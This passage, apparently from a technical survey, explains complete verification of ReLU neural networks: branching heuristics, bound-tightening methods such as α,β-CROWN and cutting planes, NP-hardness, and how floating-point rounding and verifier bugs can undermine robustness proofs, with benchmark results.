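Input splitting can also fail to finish. Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, give a two-unit network that computes the larger of two inputs $x$ and $y$, each between 0 and 1:

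$$\max(x, y) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(y - x)$$

The claim is that the output never exceeds 1. The second unit is unstable, and symbolic interval propagation gives an upper bound of 1.5. After $n$ halvings of $x$ towards 1, the bound in the last box is

$$1 + \frac{1}{2^n + 1}$$

which gets closer to 1 but never reaches it. Halving $y$ as well does not help, because the boxes near the corner (1, 1) always contain points on both sides of the line $y = x$. If the claim had any slack, such as "below 1.001", small enough boxes would prove it. A split on the second unit proves the original claim at once, since the output is $x$ on one side of the line and $y$ on the other.

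DeepSplit can also split inputs, using the same kind of score as for units. Below a fixed depth it splits only units, which keeps it complete.

Hjort and Rezine's own tool, DCut, divides the input space along the slanted line instead. It rotates the coordinates so that one axis follows the linear formula for an unstable unit's input. Cutting that axis at zero then forces the unit on or off. A linear program finds the new limits using only the inputs and the earlier cuts, not the whole network. In the example, the first pass in the rotated coordinates still gives a bound of 1.5, because the new box includes points outside the original square. With both units now known to be on, a second pass in the original coordinates gives the exact bound of 1.

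In deeper layers, a unit has separate lower and upper formulas, so DCut may need three cases: the lower formula is at least zero, the upper formula is at most zero, or zero lies between them. The unit can remain unstable in the third case, and Hjort and Rezine do not guarantee that the search ends.

In 93.5% of the queries on the collision networks, DCut needed fewer cases than ReluVal, which halves inputs. In one query, DCut had to prove 64 cases instead of 33,000. Part of the reduction may come from the tighter bounds DCut gets by using Neurify's relaxation. But DCut was faster in only 11.6% of the queries, because it has to solve linear programs to place its cuts.

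### Choosing the unit

The simplest way to rank the candidates is by gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to each one. ReluVal ranks inputs this way, and Neurify ranks units. However, a unit can strongly influence the output and still add little error to the bound.

BaBSR estimates the improvement in the bound itself. Let $\lambda$ be the slope of a unit's parallel enclosing lines, $e$ its error and $b$ the constant in its weighted sum. A backward substitution gives the coefficient $c$ of the unit's output in the final bound, with a positive sign if the bound uses the unit's upper line. The score is

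$$s = \Big|\min\big(\lambda c b,\; (\lambda - 1)c b\big) + e\max(0, c)\Big|$$

The first term estimates how the contribution of the constant would change if the unit were fixed on or off. The last term is the error the unit adds to the final bound. One backward pass gives the scores for all units. To keep the computation this small, Bunel and colleagues ignore the effect of a split on everything except the unit itself. They attribute BaBSR's poor results on the artificial networks to this shortcut, because fixing one unit in those networks nearly fixes its neighbours.

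DeepSplit's score includes some of those wider effects. Its direct part is the error that the unit adds to the relevant output bound. Its indirect part estimates how much the split would shrink the errors of later units, by tightening the ranges from which their lines are built. The total score of unit $h$ is

$$s(h) = s_{\mathrm{dir}}(h) + \sum_{h'} \alpha_{h,h'}\, s(h')$$

where the sum runs over the units $h'$ in later hidden layers. If $h$ adds a positive error to the value entering $h'$, then $\alpha_{h,h'}$ is that error divided by the upper bound on the value. If the error is negative, DeepSplit divides it by the lower bound. The calculation starts at the last hidden layer, where there is no indirect part, and works backwards.

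The full toy network, for which both kinds of bound left the claim $y_1 < 7$ undecided, is small enough to check the score by hand. The error-based method gave the value entering the third unit the errors (1, 3) and the range [−3, 7], and the unit's own lines have a slope of 0.7 and an error of 2.1. The scores are:

| Unit | Direct | Indirect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.7 | 2.1 × 1/7 = 0.3 | 1.0 |
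| Second | 2.1 | 2.1 × 3/7 = 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Third | 2.1 | 0 | 2.1 |

The second and third units have equal direct scores, but the second ranks higher once the indirect part is included. Splitting the third unit would be a waste, since it is off only when its input is exactly zero.

But the second unit is not the best choice either. When it is off, $y_1$ is at most 2, but when it is on, the upper bound is still 7 and the verifier has to split the first unit as well. Splitting the first unit at the start would have given a bound of 6 in both cases and finished the proof. The score is misleading because turning the second unit on also changes its formula from $\tfrac12 z_2$ to $z_2$. At the corner (1, −1), this raises the bound on the third unit's input by 3, which exactly cancels the reduction from removing the error. Henriksen and Lomuscio call this the propagation effect. They leave it out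 of the score because, in their experiments, it did not seem to matter much for ReLU networks.

Their measurements support the indirect part. On the two-layer MNIST network, using the direct score alone increased the time from 32 to 430 seconds and the number of cases from 8,643 to 174,040. DeepSplit as a whole was 90 times faster than VeriNet and 157 times faster than another tool, nnenum, on fully connected networks. On convolutional networks, it was 12 times faster than VeriNet and 7 times faster than nnenum. These ratios compare the total time each tool spent on its own fastest queries, which may differ between tools, so they do not predict the speed-up on any particular query.

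Li, Song and Li (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, use a failed candidate counterexample to choose which unit to split. Their method, DRG-BaB, takes as its candidate the corner of the input box where the linear bound comes closest to violating the condition, or violates it most. If the real network meets the condition there, some unit's enclosing lines must be too loose at that input. DRG-BaB scores each unit by multiplying its coefficient in the bound by the gap between its upper line and the ReLU at that input. Units for which the bound uses the lower line score zero, because the underlying verifier, α,β-CROWN, already adjusts the slope of that line but cannot move the upper line without a split.

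In the toy network, the failed candidate is (1, −1), where $z_1 = 0$ and $z_2 = 2$. At that point, the first unit's upper line is 1 above the ReLU, while the second unit's touches it. With the same bounds as before, the first three units score 0.7, 0 and 0.3, so this rule picks the first unit and only two cases are needed.

Li and colleagues motivate the method with their own example, in which one unit's input ranges from −2 to 18 and another's from −4 to 4. At the failed candidate, the gap is 1 for the wide unit and 2 for the narrow one, so a rule that favors wide ranges would make the worse choice. The example is weaker evidence against the other scores described here. The largest error is 1.8 for the wide unit and 2 for the narrow one, so with equal coefficients DeepSplit's direct score would also choose the narrow unit.

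The experiments are mixed. They compare DRG-BaB with BaBSR and with FSB, which tries out promising splits before it commits to one. The table gives the average number of cases per query on three classifiers for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and one for MNIST:

| Network | BaBSR | DRG-BaB | FSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 1,699 | 8 | 6 |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 33,533 | 52,884 | 19,768 |
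| CIFAR-10 Base | 63,474 | 48,757 | 34,936 |
| MNIST ConvBig | 911 | 996 | 651 |

A few hard queries dominate these averages. On the Wide network, DRG-BaB needed no more cases than BaBSR in 83% of the queries, but it needed more cases on average. FSB needed the fewest cases on all four networks, but its trial splits take time. On the Deep network, it averaged 10.3 seconds per query, compared with 7.1 for DRG-BaB.

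Li and colleagues also tried replacing the coefficients in their score with ordinary gradients of the network at the failed candidate. On the Deep network, this raised the average number of cases from 8 to 310,939. An ordinary gradient is zero for any unit that is off at that input, even if the unit's upper line loosens the bound.

### Why no method is fast on every network

Better splits cannot remove the exponential worst case unless a famous conjecture in computer science is false. Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete, which Bunel and colleagues credit to Katz and colleagues (2017), who introduced Reluplex. If a counterexample exists, there is a short proof of it that a computer can check quickly. A fast method for deciding this for every network would also give a fast method for every other problem whose solutions are quick to check, which most computer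 scientists believe is impossible.

A list of which units are on at the counterexample is enough for the short proof. With these states fixed, the network reduces to one linear formula, and a linear program can find a violation in polynomial time.

The other half of the result follows from turning a logic problem into a network. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses such as "$p$ or $q$ or not $r$", and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies all the clauses. 3-SAT was among the first problems shown to be NP-complete. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes a benchmark, SAT ReLU, that makes this conversion. A formula with $v$ variables and $c$ clauses becomes a network with $v$ inputs, one hidden layer of $c + 2v$ units, and two outputs. The following weights encode the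 formula.

Each input $x_i$ lies between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. "Not $x_i$" has the value $1 - x_i$. For a clause whose three terms have the values $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$, one hidden unit computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - p_1 - p_2 - p_3)$$

If every input is 0 or 1, each unit outputs 1 when all three terms in its clause are false and 0 otherwise. The first output, $y_1$, is 1 minus the sum of these units, so it equals 1 exactly when the inputs satisfy every clause.

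Inputs between 0 and 1 would defeat this. If every input is ½, each clause unit computes ReLU(−½), which is zero, and every formula would appear to have a solution. The other $2v$ units rule this out. For each variable, two of them compute

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_i - 1)$$

which is 0 at $x_i = 0$ and $x_i = 1$, and positive in between. The second output, $y_2$, adds these differences up, so it is zero only if every input is 0 or 1.

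A counterexample is an input with $y_1 \ge 1$ and $y_2 \le 0$, and one exists exactly when the formula has a solution. The network is only slightly larger than the formula, so a verifier that was fast on every ReLU network with one hidden layer would also solve 3-SAT fast. The competition uses the construction to test verifiers for bugs because the correct answers are known in advance. Half of its 100 formulas have a solution.

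The hardness result describes how the worst case grows with network size. It doesn't set a minimum time for a query about a particular network, and its proof uses networks whose weights were chosen to encode logic. A trained network may have only $k$ unstable units over a small input box, in which case a verifier needs at most $2^k$ cases, however many units the network has in total.

There is no corresponding theorem that trained networks are easy to verify, so the evidence has to come from experiments. Bunel and colleagues varied one property at a time on a set of 27 networks and found that queries took longer with more inputs and wider layers. Claims were easy to decide when they were true or false by a large margin, and much harder when they were only just true or false. They warn that 27 networks are too few for firm conclusions.

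How training arranges the weights also affects how hard a network is to verify, even when its behaviour stays the same. Kaulen and colleagues include a benchmark, ReluSplitter, in which networks are rewritten to compute the same outputs with more unstable units. This makes each query harder to verify without changing its correct answer.

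## Tighter and faster bounds inside the search

A complete verifier finishes sooner if its bounds are tighter, because it has fewer cases to check, or if they are quicker to compute, because it checks each case faster. These goals conflict, since a linear program gives fairly tight bounds but takes longer than backward substitution, which gives looser ones. α,β-CROWN, the verifier that DRG-BaB builds on, starts from backward substitution and adds adjustable parameters that tighten the bounds.

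### Optimising the slopes

Take the two-unit example again, where $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and both inputs range over [−1, 1]. If both units use the lower line $\alpha z$, with the same slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, then

$$y \;\ge\; \alpha(x_1 + x_2) + \alpha(x_1 - x_2) = 2\alpha x_1 \;\ge\; -2\alpha$$

A slope of 0 gives the exact bound here, but not for every quantity. The minimum of $y - 2x_1$ is also 0, but its lower bound is $-2(1 - \alpha)$, which is exact only when the slope $\alpha$ is 1.

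*Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method, now called α-CROWN, in which the verifier searches for the slopes. At each step, the verifier computes the gradient of the bound with respect to all the slopes and adjusts them to raise the bound. It then moves any slope outside the range from 0 to 1 back to the nearest end. In the example, the bound $-2\alpha$ rises as $\alpha$ falls, so the steps lead to 0. The bound is valid at every step, so the verifier can stop at any time without losing soundness.

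If the range of each unit's input stays fixed, the best slopes give the same bound as a linear program that encloses every ReLU in a triangle. The slopes can also do better than that program, because they affect the ranges. The third unit of the full toy network receives $s = a_1 + 3a_2$, which is never negative. With slopes of 1 in the first layer, the computed range of $s$ is [−6, 7]. With slopes of 0 it is [0, 7], so the third unit is stable. Suppose we want to bound how far $\mathrm{ReLU}(s)$ can exceed $s$. The true answer is 0, and slopes of 0 give that bound. A linear program built on the range [−6, 7] gives 42/13, or about 3.2, because the unit's upper line starts at −6 and stays fixed during the solve.

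Xu and colleagues report that computing the optimised bounds is one to two orders of magnitude faster than solving a linear program. In the example they plot, these bounds soon became tighter than those from a linear program that used the original ranges. A linear program that used the improved ranges gave slightly tighter bounds still.

### Multipliers instead of a linear program

Plain backward substitution ignores the inequality that a split adds, such as $z_1 \le 0$. Xu and colleagues prove that a search using these bounds is incomplete even after splitting every unit, partly because it can't detect contradictory splits. Their verifier therefore switched to linear programs when the number of open cases passed 12,000.

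Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, build the inequalities into the substitution. Suppose the upper bound in some case is $x_1 + x_2 + 1$, and a split requires $x_1 + x_2 \le 0$. Over the whole box the formula reaches 3, at (1, 1), but that point breaks the constraint. Choose a number $\beta \ge 0$, called a multiplier, and subtract $\beta(x_1 + x_2)$ from the formula. Wherever the constraint holds, the subtracted term is zero or negative, so the result is still an upper bound:

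$$x_1 + x_2 + 1 \;\le\; (1 - \beta)(x_1 + x_2) + 1 \;\le\; 2\,|1 - \beta| + 1$$

A multiplier of 0 removes the effect of the constraint and gives a bound of 3. A multiplier of 1 gives a bound of 1, which is the true maximum under the constraint. A multiplier of 2 is too large and gives 3 again.

Each split has its own multiplier. In the two-unit example, the claim that $y$ stays above −0.5 needed both split constraints in the case where both units are on and $y = 2x_1$. Two multipliers of 1 do the job that the linear program did there:

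$$2x_1 - (x_1 + x_2) - (x_1 - x_2) = 0$$

Both subtracted terms are at least zero in that case, so $y$ is too.

Multipliers also expose contradictory splits. If one unit receives $x_1 + x_2$ and another receives $x_1 + x_2 + 1$, no input turns the first on and the second strictly off. If the verifier tries that case, it can add $\beta(x_1 + x_2)$ to any upper bound and subtract $\beta(x_1 + x_2 + 1)$, which lowers the bound by $\beta$. The bound falls without limit as $\beta$ grows, so the verifier can discard the case.

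For a unit deeper in the network, the method adds $\beta$ to the coefficient of that unit's input, or subtracts it, when the substitution reaches the unit, then continues towards the inputs. This adds almost no computation. Gradient steps adjust the slopes and multipliers together. Wang and colleagues prove that the best values give the same bound as the linear program with split constraints when both use the same ranges, and that branch and bound with these bounds is complete. Optimising the ranges as well can give tighter bounds than the linear program, but separate parameters for every unit's range would be too many to handle, so units in the same layer share them.

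### Thousands of cases a second

Backward substitution, like running the network, consists mostly of matrix multiplications. The cases don't depend on each other, so a graphics processor (GPU) can handle many at once. Xu and colleagues processed 200 or 400 cases per batch. Solvers for linear programs are hard to run in parallel this way.

The next table shows the effect on two CIFAR-10 classifiers, with 100 queries for each and a one-hour limit per query. All three verifiers choose their splits with BaBSR or a parallel version of it. The last column of each group gives the share of queries that timed out, and the other figures are averages per query.

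| Bounds | Base: seconds | Base: cases | Base: timeouts | Deep: seconds | Deep: cases | Deep: timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear program | 2,368 | 1,021 | 36% | 2,751 | 401 | 39% |
| Optimised slopes | 695 | 119,523 | 17% | 106 | 2,455 | 1% |
| Slopes and multipliers | 226 | 509,609 | 6% | 6 | 205 | 0% |

On the Base network, the verifier with linear programs processed one case every 2.3 seconds, while β-CROWN processed more than 2,000 per second. Many of the runs in the first row hit the time limit, so their low case counts don't show that the bounds were good. The two GPU methods are easier to compare on the Deep network, where both finished nearly every query and β-CROWN needed a twelfth as many cases as the other method. Wang and colleagues took the other verifiers' figures from their developers' papers, so differences in hardware account for some of the gap in running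 time.

### The convex relaxation barrier

Better slopes and multipliers eventually stop helping. In the two-unit example, the upper bound on $y$ is 3, but the true maximum is 2. At the input (1, 0), both units receive 1. The upper line of each triangle is $\tfrac12 z + 1$, so each triangle allows an output of up to 1.5, and the sum can be 3. Both units are in the first layer and their ranges are already exact, so there is nothing left to optimise.

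This is an instance of the convex relaxation barrier, which Ferrari, Müller and colleagues credit to Salman and colleagues (2019) in *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022). A region is convex if it contains the straight segment between any two of its points. The triangle is the smallest convex region that contains a ReLU's graph over a given range. Any method that encloses each unit separately in a convex region must therefore admit everything the triangles admit.

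Splitting gets past the barrier because a split unit no longer needs an enclosure. The barrier still applies to the units that each case leaves unstable, and splitting increases the number of cases to check. Proving that $y$ is below 2.5 took five cases.

That trade-off can be worthwhile. Wang and colleagues compared β-CROWN with PRIMA, a verifier that encloses groups of ReLUs jointly but does not split. On one MNIST classifier, PRIMA proved 44.5% of 200 test images robust, taking 136 seconds per image, while β-CROWN proved 70.5%, taking 21 seconds per image. At most 76.5% of the images could be proved robust, because the rest were misclassified or successfully attacked, so β-CROWN missed at most 6% of the images. β-CROWN also proved more images robust than PRIMA on six CIFAR-10 classifiers, but by smaller margins of 0.5 to 8.5 percentage points.

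### Constraints that link several units

The other way past the barrier is to describe several units together. In the two-unit example, adding the separate upper lines gives

$$a_1 + a_2 \;\le\; \tfrac12(z_1 + z_2) + 2$$

The constant is too generous, because $z_1$ reaches 2 only when $z_2$ is 0. The stronger inequality

$$a_1 + a_2 \;\le\; \tfrac12(z_1 + z_2) + 1$$

holds everywhere in the box. Its right side equals $x_1 + 1$, and its left side is $2x_1$, $x_1 + x_2$, $x_1 - x_2$ or 0, depending on which units are on. None of these exceeds $x_1 + 1$ while both inputs stay between −1 and 1. The inequality gives $y \le 2$, so the verifier can prove that $y$ is below 2.5 without a single split.

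Ferrari and colleagues' verifier, MN-BaB, takes such multi-neuron constraints from PRIMA and enforces them inside branch and bound. It uses one multiplier per constraint, as β-CROWN uses one per split. In the example, a multiplier $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 lowers the bound to $3 - \gamma$.

The multipliers also help choose the next split. A large multiplier means the final bound depends heavily on that constraint, so MN-BaB scores each unit by its total weight in such constraints. A second rule divides the score by the amount of computation needed for the new bounds. This amount varies a lot because MN-BaB recomputes ranges only in the layers after the split unit, so splits near the output need little computation.

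Ferrari and colleagues tested the parts separately on ResNet6-A, a CIFAR-10 classifier they trained to be more accurate than the usual test networks. The table gives the share of 100 images that each version proved robust and the average time per image. At most 75% of the images could be proved robust.

| Version | Proved | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| No splits, single-unit constraints | 30% | 0.4 |
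| No splits, multi-unit constraints | 39% | 13.2 |
| BaBSR splits, single-unit constraints | 42% | 247 |
| BaBSR splits, multi-unit constraints | 47% | 213 |
| MN-BaB's own splits, multi-unit constraints | 55% | 171 |

The multi-unit constraints cut the number of cases by two to three orders of magnitude, but with BaBSR the average time fell by only 14%. Each bound takes much more computation, as the first two rows show, and images that neither version can settle count at the full time limit in both averages.

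The benefit depends on the network. On ResNet6-B, which has the same layout but was trained with stronger regularisation, multi-unit constraints raised the share proved with BaBSR only from 61% to 63%. On two small MNIST classifiers, a tool that combines PRIMA with an integer solver proved every image that could be proved, and all the branch-and-bound tools did worse. All the tools did poorly on ResNet8-A, a slightly deeper network. MN-BaB proved 23% of its images and β-CROWN 18%, though at most 70% could be proved.

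### Cutting planes

Integer programming has long used constraints of this kind. A mixed-integer program (MIP) gives each unstable ReLU a variable $\delta$ that is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off, and requires

$$a \ge 0, \quad a \ge z, \quad a \le z_u\,\delta, \quad a \le z - z_l(1 - \delta)$$

These inequalities describe the ReLU exactly if $\delta$ must be 0 or 1, and the triangle if $\delta$ may take any value from 0 to 1. The false maximum of 3 in the two-unit example has $\delta = \tfrac34$ for both units. A cutting plane, or cut, is a linear inequality that holds for every solution with whole-number $\delta$ but excludes some fractional ones. The joint inequality above is a cut that excludes the false maximum.

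Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) noticed in *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* that the fastest GPU verifiers sometimes ran out of time on queries that ordinary MIP solvers settled quickly, occasionally without any splitting. They attributed this to the solvers' cuts. Their method, GCP-CROWN, extends backward substitution to accept as a cut any linear inequality over the inputs, outputs and $\delta$ variables of units in any layers, whereas each of MN-BaB's constraints concerns a single layer. A MIP solver with its own splitting switched off produces the cuts on the CPU while the GPU works through the cases.

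Zhang and colleagues report that GCP-CROWN was the first verifier to solve every query in the oval20 benchmark, in under five seconds on average. On the harder oval21, it verified twice as many queries as the best tool in the 2021 competition. Its weakness is the MIP solver, which cannot handle the larger competition networks (14.4 to 31.6 million parameters).

### Learning from cases already proved

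A verifier can also extract constraints from its own search. Suppose it has proved a case in which units 1 and 4 are on and unit 7 is off, and the proof would have worked without the split on unit 1. Then no counterexample has unit 4 on and unit 7 off. When the verifier searches the other half, where unit 1 is off, and sets unit 4 to on, it can also set unit 7 to on without checking the case where unit 7 is off.

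NeuralSAT records such facts as logical clauses, here "unit 4 is off or unit 7 is on". This technique, conflict-driven clause learning, comes from solvers for logic problems like 3-SAT. According to its developers, whose account Kaulen and colleagues reproduce, NeuralSAT combines this logic search with a second component that bounds the network and checks whether the current on and off choices still allow a counterexample.

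*Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) introduces BICCOS, which infers cuts from the search. It would express the same fact as the inequality $\delta_4 \le \delta_7$. A clause has no effect until the search has fixed one of its units, whereas an inequality can tighten the bound while both units are still undecided. Unlike an ordinary cut, this inequality may exclude real inputs, which is safe because the verifier has already proved that none of them is a counterexample.

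BICCOS needs no MIP solver, so it runs on networks too large for GCP-CROWN's cuts, but the gains there are modest. In tests reported in *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025), BICCOS raised the number of proved queries from 119 to 121 on the competition's CIFAR-100 networks and from 135 to 138 on its TinyImageNet networks. At most 168 and 157 queries, respectively, could have been proved, because attacks found counterexamples to the rest. On the small MNIST classifier from the PRIMA comparison, BICCOS proved 76% of the images, half a percentage point below the upper bound.

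### Updating the earlier layers

Most of these verifiers compute the ranges of the hidden units at the start and reuse them throughout the search. After a split, many of these ranges are wider than necessary, but recomputing them for every case is slow. Zhou and colleagues report that it took up to 10 seconds per case for a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 units. Clip-and-Verify instead keeps the linear formulas behind the ranges and evaluates them again under the new constraints, which took 0.3 seconds in its faster form.

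Relaxed clipping shrinks the input box. If a split requires $x_1 + x_2 \le -1$ and both inputs start in [−1, 1], then neither input can be above 0. The maximum of the stored formula $x_1 + x_2 + 1$ falls from 3 on the original box to 1 on the smaller one. Complete clipping applies the constraint directly to each formula, using a multiplier, and gets the exact maximum under the constraint, which is 0. With a single constraint, the bound is a piecewise linear function of the multiplier that bends wherever an input's coefficient becomes zero, so the method can sort the bends and pick the best one without gradient steps. With several constraints, it adjusts one multiplier at a time. In a comparison where the commercial solver Gurobi was limited to ten iterations, this method was about 880 times faster at similar accuracy.

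The output bound also supplies constraints. For the claim that $y$ is below 2.5, the first upper bound was $x_1 + 2$, which proves the claim wherever $x_1 < 0.5$. Only inputs with $x_1$ between 0.5 and 1 remain. On that smaller box, each unit's input ranges from −0.5 to 2, and the new upper bound is $1.6x_1 + 0.8$, which is at most 2.4, so two rounds of bounding prove the claim without a split. In practice, Clip-and-Verify clips each half separately after every split of the input box.

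The next table compares α,β-CROWN with and without clipping on three competition benchmarks. Each entry gives the number of cases and the total time for the queries proved.

| Benchmark | No clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision networks | 7.15 million, 281 s | 2.56 million, 150 s | 1.53 million, 169 s |
| Controller certificates | 142 million, 115 s | 66.4 million, 98 s | 5.33 million, 84 s |
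| Networks for computer systems | 4.44 million, 1,581 s | 2.30 million, 1,166 s | 2.14 million, 2,846 s |

Complete clipping always left the fewest cases, but it was the fastest choice only for the controller certificates, where it cut the number of cases by 96% and the running time by 27%. On the networks for computer systems, it halved the number of cases but nearly doubled the running time.

The extra work helps most on very hard queries. For a certificate of a simulated drone's controller, α,β-CROWN without clipping gave no answer in three days. Relaxed clipping finished in 58 hours after 2.6 billion cases, and complete clipping finished in 22 hours after 1.1 billion. When the certificate covered a larger region, only complete clipping finished, in 29 hours.

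Clipping can also be combined with cuts, because it tightens the ranges that every other constraint relies on. With BICCOS, it raised the number of proved queries from 121 to 131 on the CIFAR-100 networks and from 138 to 144 on the TinyImageNet networks.

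## Whether a proof holds for the program that runs

The proofs described so far apply to a network that computes with exact real numbers, which no computer runs. The verifier approximates this network when it computes bounds, and the deployed program approximates it differently, with its own rounding, order of operations and hardware. A "safe" verdict can therefore be wrong in two ways. The verifier may be wrong about the real-number network because of rounding or a programming error, or it may be right about that network while the deployed program returns a different output.

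### How the order of a sum can change a decision

Computers usually store real numbers in floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Double precision keeps 53 binary digits (about 16 decimal ones), and single precision keeps 24 (about seven). Each operation rounds its result to a number that the format can hold, so the order of operations matters. In double precision,

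$$(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001, \qquad 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6$$

Both programs add the same three numbers, but only the second meets a condition that the output is at most 0.6.

The error can be much larger when big terms cancel. In single precision, the next number after 16,777,216 (which is $2^{24}$) is 16,777,218. Adding 1 to 16,777,216 therefore changes nothing:

$$(16{,}777{,}216 + 1) - 16{,}777{,}216 = 0, \qquad (16{,}777{,}216 - 16{,}777{,}216) + 1 = 1$$

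If the output has to stay above 0.5, the order of the sum decides whether it does.

A network consists mostly of long sums, and its developer rarely chooses their order. A GPU divides each sum among many processing units, and the division can change with the hardware and the software library. With ordinary weights the effect is small. In single precision, a sum of $n$ products differs from its exact value by at most about

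$$\frac{n}{2^{24}} \sum_{k=1}^{n} |w_k x_k|$$

whatever the order. For 784 products whose absolute values add up to 100, this is about 0.005. For the three-term sum above it is about 6, because the two large terms count in full even though they cancel.

### Verified images that a program misclassifies

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched for inputs where floating-point errors invalidate a robustness proof. They trained robust classifiers for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and verified them with MIPVerify, a complete verifier that passes each query to the Gurobi solver as a mixed-integer program. They then ran the same networks with five PyTorch convolution routines, two on CPUs and three on GPUs. For each routine, they found an image that MIPVerify had proved robust and a second image, inside the permitted set around the first,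 that the program classified differently.

To find a counterexample, Jia and Rinard darkened an image until MIPVerify could only just prove it robust. Among the inputs that proof covered, they found the point where the correct class had the smallest lead, then made tiny random changes there until rounding errors changed the predicted class. They checked in both single and double precision that the resulting image was still an input the proof covered, so it was a real counterexample for the program.

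Rounding makes this possible because it adds irregular noise to the output. In one test, Jia and Rinard changed a single input by up to $10^{-6}$, too little to switch any ReLU on or off. In exact arithmetic, the network is linear over such a range, but the computed output jumped up and down.

Practically any classifier has images this close to the edge. The smallest lead that the correct class has anywhere in the set surrounding an image changes continuously as the image changes. This lead is positive for an image that the network classifies robustly and negative for one that it misclassifies, so it must take every small positive value in between. Ordinary images are unlikely to be that close, though. Jia and Rinard had to tune the brightness to within about $10^{-7}$, so the result matters most when an attacker can choose the input.

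An attacker who can also supply the network has an easier task. Jia and Rinard built networks whose rounding errors led CROWN, an incomplete verifier, to wrong results. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) describes networks that use rounding errors to make a complete verifier miscalculate their robustness. This attack relied on numerical weaknesses in the verifier's mixed-integer solver, which a verifier based only on bound propagation doesn't use. A company that relies on robustness proofs when accepting networks from outside suppliers would be exposed to both kinds of attack.

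### Rounding outwards

The standard defence against a verifier's own rounding errors is outward rounding. The verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so its interval always contains the exact result. This doesn't necessarily cover rounding errors in the deployed program.

The three-term sum shows the gap. A verifier that cancels the large terms first gets the interval [1, 1], which is correct for the real-number network and proves that the output is above 0.5. A program that adds in the other order returns 0. If the verifier follows the program's order and precision, outward rounding gives

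$$16{,}777{,}216 + 1 \in [16{,}777{,}216,\; 16{,}777{,}218]$$

and, after the subtraction, [0, 2]. This interval contains the program's result, and the verifier correctly fails to prove the condition.

A malicious supplier could exploit the gap by building a two-class network that behaves normally under one order of operations and swaps the classes under another. The network is harmless over the real numbers, so a verifier that bounds only the real-number output would correctly report "safe", but the deployed network would still swap the classes.

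Symbolic interval propagation makes it harder to follow the program step by step, because it gets its tighter bounds by rearranging the calculation. In the two-unit example, it cancelled the terms in $x_2$, but the deployed program computes $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$ separately and rounds each one.

A verifier can allow for this by widening every unit's range by the error that the formula above gives. The proof then holds for every order of summation, provided that the verifier also rounds its own bounds outwards. However, the bounds are looser and the verifier is no longer complete, because it returns "unknown" for a claim that is true by less than the allowance. The formula also covers only plain sums, and one of the five PyTorch routines used Winograd convolution, which replaces the sum with a faster but less accurate calculation. Jia and Rinard note that some existing frameworks already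 track the rounding of plain sums. They expect the same approach could extend to Winograd convolution, but nobody had yet studied how well it would work.

PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, is one tool whose developers claim floating-point soundness. Their description for the 2026 competition, which Ladner and colleagues reproduce, limits the claim to CPUs. PyRAT can also use a GPU for larger networks. It competed on a machine without a GPU in 2025 and with one in 2026, so the claim may not apply to all of its 2026 results.

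Modelling the deployed arithmetic exactly would avoid the need for an allowance. Some logic solvers can do this in principle, but according to Jia and Rinard, the ones used in practice to verify networks all relied on inexact arithmetic because exact reasoning was too slow. Jia and Rinard suggest quantised networks as an alternative. These compute with integers, and integer sums are exact in any order as long as no value overflows. But quantising a network changes its weights, so the quantised version needs its own proof.

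### Wrong answers on planted counterexamples

Apart from rounding, a verifier can contain ordinary programming errors, which are hard to notice when the verdict is "safe". In the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported "safe" on every query about a set of vision transformers, a type of image classifier, and no other tool found a counterexample. The verdicts later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) cites this case as a reason to test verifiers on queries whose correct answer is known to be "unsafe".

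Most verifiers first run a quick attack, and if the attack finds a counterexample, the part that produces proofs never runs. To test that part, SoundnessBench needs counterexamples that attacks miss. Its developers picked random inputs with random labels, chose one point near the edge of the box around each input, and trained a network to misclassify those points by a small margin while resisting attacks everywhere else in each box. They kept a counterexample only if much stronger attacks also failed to find it, including one with 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each. This left 206 counterexamples in 26 small networks. The benchmark also includes ordinary queries, so a developer can't pass by always answering "unsafe".

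The next table gives the number of wrong "safe" verdicts for each type of network that had at least one, with the number of planted counterexamples in brackets.

| Verifier | Average pooling (20) | Tanh units (18) | Vision transformers (20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting units | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting inputs | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting units | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting inputs | 4 | 0 | 0 |
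| Marabou, 2023 version | 0 | 10 | 19 |

The errors in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both came from auto_LiRPA, the library they use to compute bounds. An average-pooling layer replaces each small patch of values with its mean, and auto_LiRPA computed bounds as if the distance between neighbouring patches always equalled the patch width. When the two differed, it returned wrong bounds without a warning. Its developers have since fixed the error. Marabou's developers again suspected the connection to an external solver, but the exact cause remained unknown.

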